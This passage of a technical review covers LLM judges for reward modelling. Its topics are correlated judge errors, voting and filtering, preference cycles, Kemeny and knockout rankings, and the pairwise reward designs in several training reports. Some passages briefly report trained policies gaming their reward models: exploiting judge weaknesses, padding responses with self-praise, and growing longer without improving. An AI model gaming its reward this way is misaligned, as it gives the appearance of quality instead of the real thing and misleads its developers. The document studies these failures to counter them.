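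Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop their errors from being correlated. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one judge per family was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the full panel's 2.18. Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels, because every judge that answers correctly then appears to make the same error.

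*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a higher but still modest 3.5 effective votes from ten open-weight judges. A statistical test that treated all ten votes as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. Anyone who reports 1,000 votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations makes the same mistake.

The same formula shows why a panel can still be better than rerunning one judge. If a judge has an error rate $e$, and two of its runs disagree on a share $d$ of pairs, the correlation between the errors of the two runs is

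$$\phi = 1 - \frac{d}{2e(1-e)}.$$

If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and two of its runs disagree on 5%, the correlation between the runs' errors is 0.84. Nine runs are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, fewer than the two from Kohli's panel.

*OSReward* gives a similar result for judges that decide whether a computer-using agent completed its task. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict for 99% of the agents' records, which they take as a sign that the pool contains useful information that is lost in voting. But that figure is easy to reach with only two possible verdicts, since a pool with one judge that always answers "success" and another that always answers "failure" would score 100%.

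Extra judges are expensive. Judging each of the benchmark's 1,019 records once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. At those prices, judging a million records once would cost about $98,000 or $44,000. Longer reasoning was no substitute for extra judges, as it gained a few points for the weakest judges and almost nothing for the strongest.

Qian and colleagues tried to give better judges more influence without using human labels. Their judges were eight small open-weight models, which compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The researchers assumed that judge $k$ prefers summary $i$ to summary $j$ with probability

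$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau_k}\right),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the summaries' quality scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number per judge, $\tau_k$. A small $\tau_k$ means that the judge's preferences respond sharply to differences in quality, and a large one means that they are weak or erratic. The method estimates the scores and the $\tau_k$ values together from the judges' probabilities, so an erratic judge has less effect on the result.

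With equal weights, the jury's rankings had an average correlation of 0.494 with human ratings. The new method raised this to 0.505, but the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 by itself. The method's advantage is therefore that it matches the best of the eight judges without anyone having to identify that judge. It can't detect an error that all the judges share, and Qian and colleagues warn that greater agreement doesn't mean shared biases have gone.

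### Averaging and filtering the runs

When the judge chooses between two letters, averaging its verdicts picks the same winner as a majority vote but also preserves the margin. Votes of 5–4 and 9–0 for A both give the verdict A, but their averages are 0.56 and 1, counting A as 1 and B as 0. If token probabilities are available, averaging those instead keeps even more information.

In Qian and colleagues' tests on summaries, six of the eight judges produced slightly better rankings when the researchers reduced each probability to a plain win or loss. The probabilities had a clear advantage only when the researchers combined all eight judges, with a correlation of 0.494 compared with 0.473 for plain wins and losses. A single judge's probabilities can be so inconsistent that their size is misleading, and combining judges evens out some of that noise.

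Averaging is more useful when the judge gives scores, because many scores tie. Liu and Wang's judge evaluates each response separately against a list of criteria. Averaging five judgments per response raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.5% for one version of the judge and from 69.1% to 73.8% for another. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, since ties counted as errors. Comparing one pair this way takes ten judgments instead of two.

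*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results on filtering, though they concern scores for single responses rather than verdicts on pairs. The 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own evaluation principles, criticizes the responses, and scores each one from 1 to 10. The researchers ran it several times, shuffled the responses before each run, and added up each response's scores. Over 32 runs the totals can range from 32 to 320, so they can separate responses that a single run would score equally.

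A run with badly chosen principles can still distort the total. The researchers therefore trained a second, discriminative model to predict whether a run's judgment was correct, and added up only the scores from the half of the runs it rated highest. The table shows the average result over several reward-model benchmarks.

| Number of runs | All runs counted | Best-rated half only |
|---|---|---|
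| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first seven extra runs added 2.7 points, and the next 24 added only 0.4. The total gain is smaller when the baseline is one run with greedy decoding instead of one sampled run. The greedy run scored 69.9, and 32 runs without the filter scored only 1.1 points higher. The researchers also trained a conventional judge from the same base model, on as much of the same data as it could use, and it gained less from voting. Eight votes raised its score from 67.0 to 67.6, or to 68.1 when the votes were weighted by token probability.

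Filtering was a better use of compute than more votes. Keeping only the run that the filter rated best out of 32 gave a score of 71.5, slightly more than adding up all 32. Eight runs with the filter also beat 32 without it, and needed about a quarter as much generated text, since the filter outputs only a number. But unlike plain voting, filtering requires the developer to first train the filter on judgments already labelled as correct or incorrect.

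## What do noisy verdicts do to a ranking of several responses?

A developer who samples 8 or 16 responses to a prompt usually wants to pick the best one or rank them all. Each verdict covers only one pair, so the developer must choose which pairs to compare and how to combine the verdicts. Those choices determine how much a wrong verdict harms the result.

### Three ways to build a ranking

The most thorough method compares every pair and ranks the responses by win count. Wang and colleagues use it in their work on ranking-based rewards. With $m$ responses it takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows faster than the $m \log m$ they give as its complexity. A wrong verdict moves one win from one response to another and doesn't change the other verdicts.

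Sorting takes fewer comparisons because it infers some results from earlier ones. One version, binary insertion, adds responses to a ranked list one at a time. It compares each new response with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until only one place is left. An early mistake can leave a response far from its correct place. If the best response arrives last and loses to the fourth of the seven already ranked, it can finish no higher than fifth. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for adding a new model to a leaderboard. After the first comparison, each opponent is the one closest to the new model's estimated strength.

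A knockout tournament pairs the responses, drops the losers and repeats until one remains.

| Method | Comparisons for 8 responses | Comparisons for 16 responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | A win count for every response |
| Binary insertion (worst case) | 17 | 49 | A full order |
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | The winner only |

Taking eight votes per comparison multiplies these numbers by eight, so 8 responses require 224 calls to compare all pairs, up to 136 to sort and 56 for a knockout.

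### How random errors create cycles

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the judge gets each of the three verdicts wrong independently with probability $f$. Two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles. In one, only the verdict on A and C is wrong, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the other, that verdict is right but both of the others are wrong, so B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. The probability of a cycle is therefore

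$$f(1-f)^2 + f^2(1-f) = f(1-f).$$

For a judge that picks at random, this is 25%. At $f = 0.136$, the mean flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it is about 12%. Using the flip rate this way assumes that the judge's majority verdicts are correct.

Eight responses contain 56 sets of three, so an error rate of 13.6% on every pair would produce 6.6 cycles on average. Sixteen responses contain 560 sets and would produce about 66. Real judges should do better, because the best and worst of three responses are usually easier to tell apart than responses next to each other in the ranking. If the error rate is 13.6% for neighbors but 2% for the best and worst, the probability of a cycle in each set of three falls to 3.3%.

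A developer can count the cycles without checking every set. In three responses that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. A response with $s_i$ wins does this in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ sets, so the number of cycles among $n$ responses is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend this count as a check on a judge. They divide it by the largest possible number of cycles, which is 20 for 8 responses and 168 for 16, and subtract the result from 1 to get a coefficient of consistency. The coefficient can mislead for small groups, because a judge that picks winners at random produces an average of 14 cycles among 8 responses and so scores 0.3 rather than 0.

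A judge that produces few cycles can still change its rankings from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models rank households for housing assistance and patients for emergency care. On all four datasets, the Llama model produced the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs, even though Qwen produced the most cycles on three of them. A judge can also be inaccurate without producing any cycles, as it would be if it always preferred the longer response.

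Voting works well against cycles caused by independent errors. Taking the majority of three votes reduces an error rate of 13.6% to 5.0% and the probability of a cycle to 4.8%. With nine votes, the probability of a cycle is below 0.4%.

### Cycles that more votes do not remove

Other cycles come from the judge's criteria. Suppose that a third of a judge's reasoning traces emphasize accuracy, a third completeness and a third clarity, and that the three criteria rank the responses differently:

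| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Each of the three criteria gives a consistent order, but A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with raters instead of criteria, to show how a majority can form a cycle when no individual rater does.

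More votes make this kind of cycle more likely. The probability of a cycle is 33% with one vote per pair and 63% with nine, and it approaches 100% as votes accumulate, because the cycle is a real feature of the judge's preferences. The same cycle can occur without randomness if the judge always compares A and B on accuracy, B and C on completeness, and C and A on clarity.

The best evidence that language models behave this way comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young's *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every two items within each of four lists of 50: cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes, and people to sacrifice in a self-driving-car dilemma. The models saw each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

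The researchers tested whether random noise around a single ordering could explain the choices. If every item has one score and the noise works the same way for every item, a model that chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule by more than chance could explain in nearly every combination of model and list, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

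A statistical model that mixes several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. In 8 of the 28 combinations it was 1.0, so multiple orderings can't be the whole explanation.

The test is also stricter than a search for cycles. Preferences of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 70% for A over C break the rule, but a majority vote still gives the order A, B, C. Noise that varies between pairs could also break the rule, even if there is only one ordering. Choosing between jokes or isotopes is also a different task from judging two responses to a prompt, so the study makes persistent cycles in reward models plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

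Pokharel and colleagues offer a second argument that noise around one ordering is not enough to explain the cycles. In a simulation with equally spaced items, the share of sets that form cycles shrinks as items are added, because most items are then far apart and easy to compare. In their real data, the share stayed roughly constant. But they varied the number of items mainly by drawing random subsets from one fixed collection of verdicts, and the average share in such subsets equals the share in the whole collection, whatever caused the cycles.

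### How often cycles occur

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time to the instructions in AlpacaEval. The judges ran at temperature zero, and the researchers averaged two calls in each order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%.

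Most of these cases depend on ties rather than cycles. The researchers treated an average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted a set as inconsistent if, for instance, A beat B and B beat C but A tied with C. Without the tie rule, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models being compared were similar in quality, as expected if the errors are random.

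For the three closely matched models, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of inconsistent instructions from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie rule. This happened even though the verdicts became less sensitive to the order of the responses. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria without asking it to reason made almost no difference, with 64 inconsistent instructions instead of 68.

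Xu and colleagues blame both position bias and shifting criteria, but their evidence for shifting criteria is thin. When the judge did not use reasoning, swapping the order of the responses reversed none of the three preferences on 217 instructions for the closely matched models. Only one of the 68 inconsistent cases was among those 217. The other 67 need not all come from position bias, because close pairs are prone to both problems.

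The inconsistencies largely averaged out over many instructions. When the researchers compared 20 models using average win rates, they found no cycles. Cycles are therefore a greater concern when ranking responses to a single prompt than when ranking models on a large benchmark. But when the researchers ranked the models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, changing that opponent left only 61% of positions unchanged on average.

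*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, on 30 articles with 8 summaries each, a group size that developers use in reinforcement learning. The judges compared each pair of summaries three times, without reasoning, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

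Gupta and Kumar argue that the low overall rate hides a widespread problem. Some of that contrast is arithmetic, because each article has 56 sets of three, so a 2% rate means about one cycle per article. The uneven spread of cycles across articles is more worrying. When Mistral-Small-3.1 judged coherence, 17 of the 56 sets for one article (30.4%) were cycles. The maximum possible is 20, and coin tosses would produce 14 on average. A developer would have learned almost nothing from ranking those eight summaries by win count.

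*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports higher rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures exclude sets in which one answer has already beaten both of the others. Those sets can't form a cycle, so leaving them out raises the percentages.

### Choosing an order when the verdicts conflict

A ranking must contradict at least one verdict in every cycle. The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest votes in total. Suppose that a judge votes eight times on each pair of four responses:

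| Pair | Votes | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B and D | 8–0 | B |
| A and B | 7–1 | A |
| B and C | 6–2 | B |
| A and D | 6–2 | A |
| C and A | 5–3 | C |
| D and C | 5–3 | D |

These verdicts contain two three-way cycles. In one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the other, A beats D, D beats C and C beats A. Counting wins doesn't give a full ranking either, because A and B tie with two wins each, and C and D tie with one each.

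Any order contradicts at least 11 votes, the total number of minority votes across all pairs. Ranking A above C, despite C's 5–3 win, breaks both cycles and adds only two contradicted votes, because the order then contradicts the five votes for C instead of the three for A. The resulting order, A, B, D, C, contradicts 13 of the 48 votes, fewer than any other order.

Davenport and Kalagnanam (2004), in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, developed a faster, greedy procedure because finding the Kemeny ranking can take impractically long when there are many candidates. Wang and colleagues use it in training and report a small gain from doing so. It settles the most lopsided pairs first:

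1. B beats D by 8–0, so B goes above D.
2. A beats B by 7–1, so A goes above B. It must then also be above D.
3. B beats C by 6–2, so B goes above C. A must then also be above C.
4. C's 5–3 win over A would close a cycle, so the procedure ignores it.
5. D beats C by 5–3, so D goes above C.

The result is again A, B, D, C. If the developer recalculates the win counts from this order, they become 3, 2, 1 and 0.

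The greedy procedure doesn't always find the Kemeny ranking, and the two orders can differ greatly. Suppose B beats both C and D by 8–0, A beats B by 7–1, C and D each beat A by 6–2, and C beats D by 6–2. The procedure first puts B above C and D, then A above B, so it has to ignore A's losses to C and D. Its order is A, B, C, D, which contradicts 15 votes. The Kemeny ranking is B, C, D, A, which contradicts 13 votes and puts A last instead of first.

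There is little reason to accept the approximation for groups this small. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check directly. Sixteen have about 21 trillion, but a standard method that builds the ranking up from smaller subsets considers only 65,536 subsets.

It is unclear whether the Kemeny ranking is closer to human opinion. Gupta and Kumar ranked the eight summarization systems for coherence using an exact method of this kind and using plain win rates. Compared with win rates, the exact method was closer to the human ranking for one judge, further from it for another and equally close for two. Each difference was only as large as swapping one pair of systems would produce, so the test doesn't show which method is better. It also provides little evidence about conflicts within a single prompt, where cycles do the most damage.

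No method can recover a true order if the judge's criteria really conflict. In the example with accuracy, completeness and clarity, the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B all contradict the same expected number of votes, so a few chance votes would decide which one the Kemeny method returned.

### How fragile is a knockout?

A knockout tournament compares too few pairs to reveal a cycle. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on which two are compared first.

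A knockout tournament also eliminates the best response after a single wrong verdict. If the best of eight responses wins each match with a probability of 86.4%, it wins all three rounds with a probability of 0.864³, or about 65%. With 16 responses there are four rounds, and the probability falls to about 56%. The real probability depends on the opponents, since a weak response is easier to beat than a close rival.

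A knockout can pick the best response about as often as comparing all pairs, with fewer calls. Suppose a judge is right 86.4% of the time on every pair of four responses. Ranking by win count, with ties broken at random, picks the best response 74% of the time. A two-round knockout picks it 75% of the time with half as many calls. A developer who wants only the winner may do better to use extra calls for voting within the knockout. With eight responses, taking three votes per match raises the chance that the best one wins from 65% to 86% and uses 21 calls, provided that the judge's errors are independent. Comparing all pairs has the advantage of giving every response a score.

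*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less fragile knockout tournament for mathematics. Its judge reads two solutions, reasons about both, and labels each one correct or incorrect instead of choosing the better one. The tournament groups solutions with the same final answer into teams and only matches solutions from different teams. If the judge labels only one solution correct, that solution advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both drop out. The tournament can stop once all remaining solutions share an answer.

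The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 432,000 example judgments from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then used it to select from 16, 32 or 64 solutions written by each of three language models. The table shows the average share of problems solved. Majority voting here means choosing the most common final answer, without a judge.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
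| Best reward model that scores solutions | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Majority voting on final answers | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

A version of the judge trained on less data labeled solutions correctly only 70.4% of the time on MATH-500 and 64.2% on Olympiad Bench. A judge of the same kind that saw one solution at a time did worse, at 67.7% and 56.9%. The teams probably help explain how such an error-prone judge could still improve selection. If 20 of 64 solutions have the right answer, the judge can wrongly eliminate as many as 19 of them and that answer still wins, because only one has to survive.

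That protection is weakest on hard problems, where few solutions have the right answer. On Olympiad Bench the knockout beat majority voting by only 1.1 points on average, and did worse in two of the nine combinations of language model and number of solutions. Open-ended responses, such as letters or essays, can't be grouped into teams by their final answer, so a knockout among them has the same weakness as the simple version.

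## How do training runs turn verdicts into rewards?

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every response, but a verdict only ranks two responses. To convert verdicts into rewards, a developer has to choose what to compare each response against, which part of the judge's output to use as the reward, and how many comparisons to run. For 16 responses to one prompt, published designs require between 15 and 240 calls to the judge.

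### Using the probability of a word

The judge that Xu and colleagues built at ByteDance writes no reasoning trace. It reads a response $y$ from the policy and an anchor response $y^*$, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether one is better than the other. The reward comes from the token probabilities of those words, averaged over two calls with the roles reversed:

$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid y \succ y^*) + p(\text{no} \mid y^* \succ y)\Big].$$

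Here $y \succ y^*$ stands for the question of whether $y$ is better than $y^*$. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 in the first call and "no" a probability of 0.6 in the second, the reward is 0.7. A response identical to the anchor always gets 0.5, even if the judge is biased toward the word "yes" or toward one position. The researchers also trained the judge to be consistent by putting both orders of every pair in the same batch and adding a small penalty for preferences that changed with the order.

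They compare the averaging to an ensemble, which reduces variance, but for a judge that samples no text it mainly protects against position bias.

A probability shows how close the call was, but it changes little near 0 or 1. If the judge's internal score for "yes" minus its score for "no" rises from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the difference rises from 4 to 5, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.993. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the policy gains little from exploiting the judge on prompts where its response already beats the anchor. Their argument depends on PPO, the algorithm they used. GRPO would largely undo the effect, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges small differences.

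*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a worse outcome for a more recent model. Rewards based on the judge's internal preference scores saturated during training, so responses that were barely better than the anchor, or no better, received almost the maximum reward. A judge that reasons first is especially prone to this, because its reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge writes it.

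A reasoning judge can instead end its trace with a score for its confidence that the response beats the anchor. The developer converts this score into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry formula. A score of 2 becomes $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, and subtracting a length penalty of 0.5 first would reduce the win rate to 0.82. The win rate preserves some information about how close the comparison was, though the score can still change from run to run.

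Comparing responses with an anchor creates a further problem for PPO, which trains a value model to predict the reward while the response is still incomplete. The reward depends on the anchor, which the policy isn't given. A value model given the anchor has different information from the policy, but without the anchor it can't predict the win rate accurately. Xu and colleagues tried value models with and without the anchor. For the version without it, they trained a discriminative model to imitate the judge's win rates using differences between its scores, then trained the value model on those scores. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no value model.

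### One verdict against a reference

The Chinese developer MiniMax used a simpler reward. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the judge compares each response with a reference answer and returns −1 if the response is worse, 0 if the two are similar and 1 if it is better. Several models wrote candidate reference answers. Once the judge was trained, MiniMax picked the most suitable reference for each prompt through a Swiss-system tournament, a format used in chess that pairs competitors with similar scores.

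The choice of reference matters because one that is too weak often provides no information. If each response has a 95% chance of beating it, there is a 44% chance that all 16 responses in a group will win, which makes every advantage zero. A single wrong verdict in such a group is worse than no information. If 15 responses get 1 and the judge wrongly gives the other −1, GRPO's formula gives that response an advantage of −3.87 and the others 0.26 each. MiniMax's CISPO algorithm calculates advantages the same way, although the company also clipped and normalised values to limit the effect of extreme rewards.

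A fixed reference also becomes easier to beat as the policy improves. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, considered using the best response from an earlier round of training as the reference, but rejected the idea for this reason. They train models for creative writing and instead pick one response at random from the group the policy has just written. The judge compares the others with it, writing a critique and scoring both responses from 0 to 10. If $S_i$ is the response's score and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's, the reward is

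$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}}, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers use this number directly as the advantage, without subtracting a group mean. They reason that the rewards should average zero, since a randomly chosen reference is equally likely to be better or worse than another response. That holds only on average over many prompts. When the reference is very poor, nearly every response gets 1, so the policy learns to repeat all of them. The researchers therefore discard a prompt when too many of its rewards are the same (at least 13 in a group of 16).

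They also tried two votes per comparison, and gave a response 1 only if it won both. Leaving ties aside, this lowers the average reward from zero to minus the probability that the two votes disagree, so a judge whose votes disagree 30% of the time produces an average reward of −0.3. The second vote made little difference to the policy's scores, which rose from 8.29 to 8.35 on WritingBench, a public test, and from 3.84 to 3.86 on the researchers' own test.

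The *Writing-Zero* judge was right on only 57.5% of the pairs in an internal creative-writing test, or 59.2% with eight votes. A discriminative model was right on 64.7% of them, yet the policy trained with it scored only 2.83 on the researchers' writing test, and some of its responses turned into gibberish. That policy also added passages praising or justifying its own work that were about seven times as long on average. This suggests that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. It doesn't show that comparing pairs caused the improvement, because the researchers changed the reward model and the training algorithm at the same time.

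*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar method that calls the judge twice per comparison, once with the responses in each order. In a group of 16, one random response serves as the reference for the other 15, so the group takes 30 calls. The reference's reward is its average score over all the comparisons, so it is based on 30 judgments, while the reward for each of the other responses is based on two.

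The Beam developers balance the order of the two answers without calling the judge a second time. Their judge compares the policy's final answer with an anchor on nine attributes and returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, which become rewards between 0 and 1. For each prompt, the policy's answer is either first in every comparison or second in every comparison. If the judge adds one level, worth 0.25, to whichever answer comes first, then all 16 rewards for a prompt where the policy's answer comes first rise by 0.25, and GRPO removes the increase when it subtracts the mean. If the developers had randomised the order for each response, about half of the group would have received a higher reward only because of their position.

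The bias cancels exactly only if it is the same for every response. Some of it remains because a response already at the highest level can't be raised further, and because position tends to matter more in close comparisons.

In the same project, scores for separate responses covered only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. Dividing by the standard deviation would widen this spread but also amplify the noise, so a narrow spread is harmful if the judge's random errors don't shrink with it.

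### NVIDIA's ring

An alternative is to compare the responses in a group with one another. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has the policy write 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per training step. NVIDIA arranges each prompt's responses in a ring, and a reasoning judge with 235 billion parameters compares each response with the next one, and the last with the first. This takes 16 calls to the judge per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Comparing all pairs would take 120 calls per prompt, or 15,360 per step.

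For each match, the judge gives two helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking from 1 to 6, the same format as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. A ranking of 3 or lower favors the first response. If the helpfulness scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ are equal, the ranking $s_r$ breaks the tie:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5).$$

Before any adjustment for length, a response's reward is the average of its scores from its two matches. The table shows an example with a ring of four invented responses.

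| Match | Helpfulness scores | Ranking | Scores after tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 4 | 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| B and C | 4 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 |
| C and D | 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 and 2 |
| D and A | 2 and 5 | 6 | 2 and 5 |

A gets (4.5 + 5)/2 = 4.75, B gets 3.75, C gets 3 and D gets 2. If the judge had ranked the first match 4 instead of 3, the smallest possible change, A and B would have tied at 4.25.

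The reward is based on helpfulness scores rather than a count of wins, which would give the third-best of 16 responses nothing if its only matches were against the best two. But unless two scores tie, the reward depends on whether a 4 in one match means the same as a 4 in another, which is the problem that comparing responses was supposed to solve. The ranking, which is the direct comparison, has no effect unless the scores tie, even if it contradicts them. When they do tie, the ranking can create a larger gap than the judge can produce with helpfulness scores alone. For example, two responses with scores of 4 and a ranking of 1 end up with 6.5 and 1.5.

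Luck also matters when responses have the same score. A response that scores 4 gains at least half a point when matched against a slightly weaker response that also scores 4, and loses at least half a point against a slightly stronger one. With only two neighbors, these gains and losses may not balance out.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* says that each response is judged twice in different positions to reduce position bias. The ring already does this, because every response comes first in one match and second in the other. A constant bonus for the first position would add the same amount to every reward, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean. If NVIDIA also ran every match in both orders, it needed 32 calls and averaged four judgments into each reward. The description of "exactly N comparisons", with rewards averaged over two matches, fits 16 calls better.

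During training, the policy's responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning, which the judge never sees. NVIDIA adjusted the rewards to give the response with the shortest reasoning in a group 0.5 points more than the one with the longest, and did the same for answer length. It also gave the response with the shortest reasoning, and the one with the shortest answer, another 0.5 if its quality reward was in the group's top fifth. These changes made the policy about 30% less verbose without reducing its accuracy. But the adjustments are similar in size to the judge's noise. If the judge scores a response one point too high in one of its two matches, the response's reward rises by 0.5, as much as the shortest answer gains over the longest from the length adjustment.

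### Back to all pairs, then to an anchor

A few months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained another NVIDIA model from the same pretrained base and went back to comparing all 120 pairs, which they say was to ensure high-quality training signals. They kept the earlier method of combining scores and its adjustments for length, so each response's reward now averaged its scores from 15 matches instead of two. Because every response is compared with every other, its reward no longer depends on whether its neighbors happen to be strong or weak.

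The new model scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard v2, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 67.7 for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. However, much of the training also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the extra comparisons contributed. The extra comparisons were feasible partly because this stage of training was short. At 128 prompts per step, about 30 steps required about 461,000 calls, while a ring would have required about 61,000.

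The order of the responses needs more care when the judge compares all pairs than when it compares them in a ring. If a program always presents the pairs as 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and so on, response 1 always comes first and response 16 always comes second. A judge that favors the first position would then give higher rewards to responses earlier in the list. The developer can prevent this by randomizing the order within each pair or by judging each pair in both orders. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses both orders in its most thorough method. For 16 responses, using both orders takes 240 calls and bases each reward on 30 judgments.

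Developers also differ in how much information they take from each match. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) rewards each response with the share of its matches that it wins. With 16 responses, each win adds 1/15 to the reward, whether the judge thought the winner was slightly or much better. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses a prompt that has the judge pick a winner or declare a tie on each criterion in a list, which gets more information from each call. Comparing every pair among eight responses this way takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

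NVIDIA's next reports focus more on the judge than on the number of comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) notes that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable than the policy. A reasoning judge reduces the problem, but many failures remain, so NVIDIA built a new judge from the Ultra model. Developers can give this judge a list of principles, and it then scores and ranks the two responses on each principle before doing so overall. Only the overall scores count toward the reward.

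In October 2026, NVIDIA switched from comparing neighbors in a ring to comparing every response with the same response from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open-weight model (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). The reward also now uses the mean of the scores on separate criteria instead of the overall score. Both comparison methods need 16 calls, so the number of calls doesn't explain the switch. A likely advantage of the new method is that all 16 responses face the same opponent. Averaging several criteria also produces fewer ties than a single score from 1 to 5. But if one reasoning trace produces all the scores, they aren't independent, because a mistake in that trace can affect several of them.

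### How much depends on a single verdict?

The table compares the designs for a group of 16 responses, assuming one call per comparison unless a developer mentions more.

| Design | Calls | Judgments behind one reward | What the reward records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 15 | 1 | Better or not |
| *MiniMax-M1* | 16 | 1 | Worse, similar or better |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 16 | 1 | One of five levels |
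| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 16 | 1 | Mean score over several criteria |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 16 | 2 | Mean of two scores |
| *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, random reference | 30 | 2 (30 for the reference) | Mean score |
| Xu and colleagues | 32 | 2, without reasoning traces | A probability |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 | 15 | Mean of 15 scores |
| *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, all pairs | 240 | 30 | Mean score |

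Suppose a response deserves to win every comparison, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each verdict has a 13.6% chance of being wrong, the error rate used earlier. A reward based on one verdict is 0 instead of 1 in 13.6% of cases. If the reward is the average of two verdicts, it is 0 in only 1.8% of cases, but 0.5 in another 23.5%. With 15 verdicts, the reward is 0.86 on average and falls below 0.5 in about 0.03% of cases. Its standard deviation is 0.34 with one verdict, 0.24 with two and 0.09 with 15.

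Comparing all pairs also yields more judgments per call than comparing each response with an outside anchor, because each verdict contributes to two rewards instead of one. With 120 calls and a group of 16 responses, a developer could collect 15 judgments per response from all pairs, but only seven or eight against an anchor. The disadvantage is that a wrong verdict distorts two rewards, raising one and lowering the other.

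These figures cover only errors caused by chance. More comparisons don't correct a preference for long responses, so developers add separate corrections for length. The Beam developers subtract a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer. Before training the policy, MiniMax tried to remove the preference from the judge with more varied examples and examples designed to expose the weakness, but the policy often still learned to write longer responses. The company now monitors length throughout training and recalibrates the judge whenever responses grow longer without getting better.

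## What does verdict noise do to reinforcement learning?

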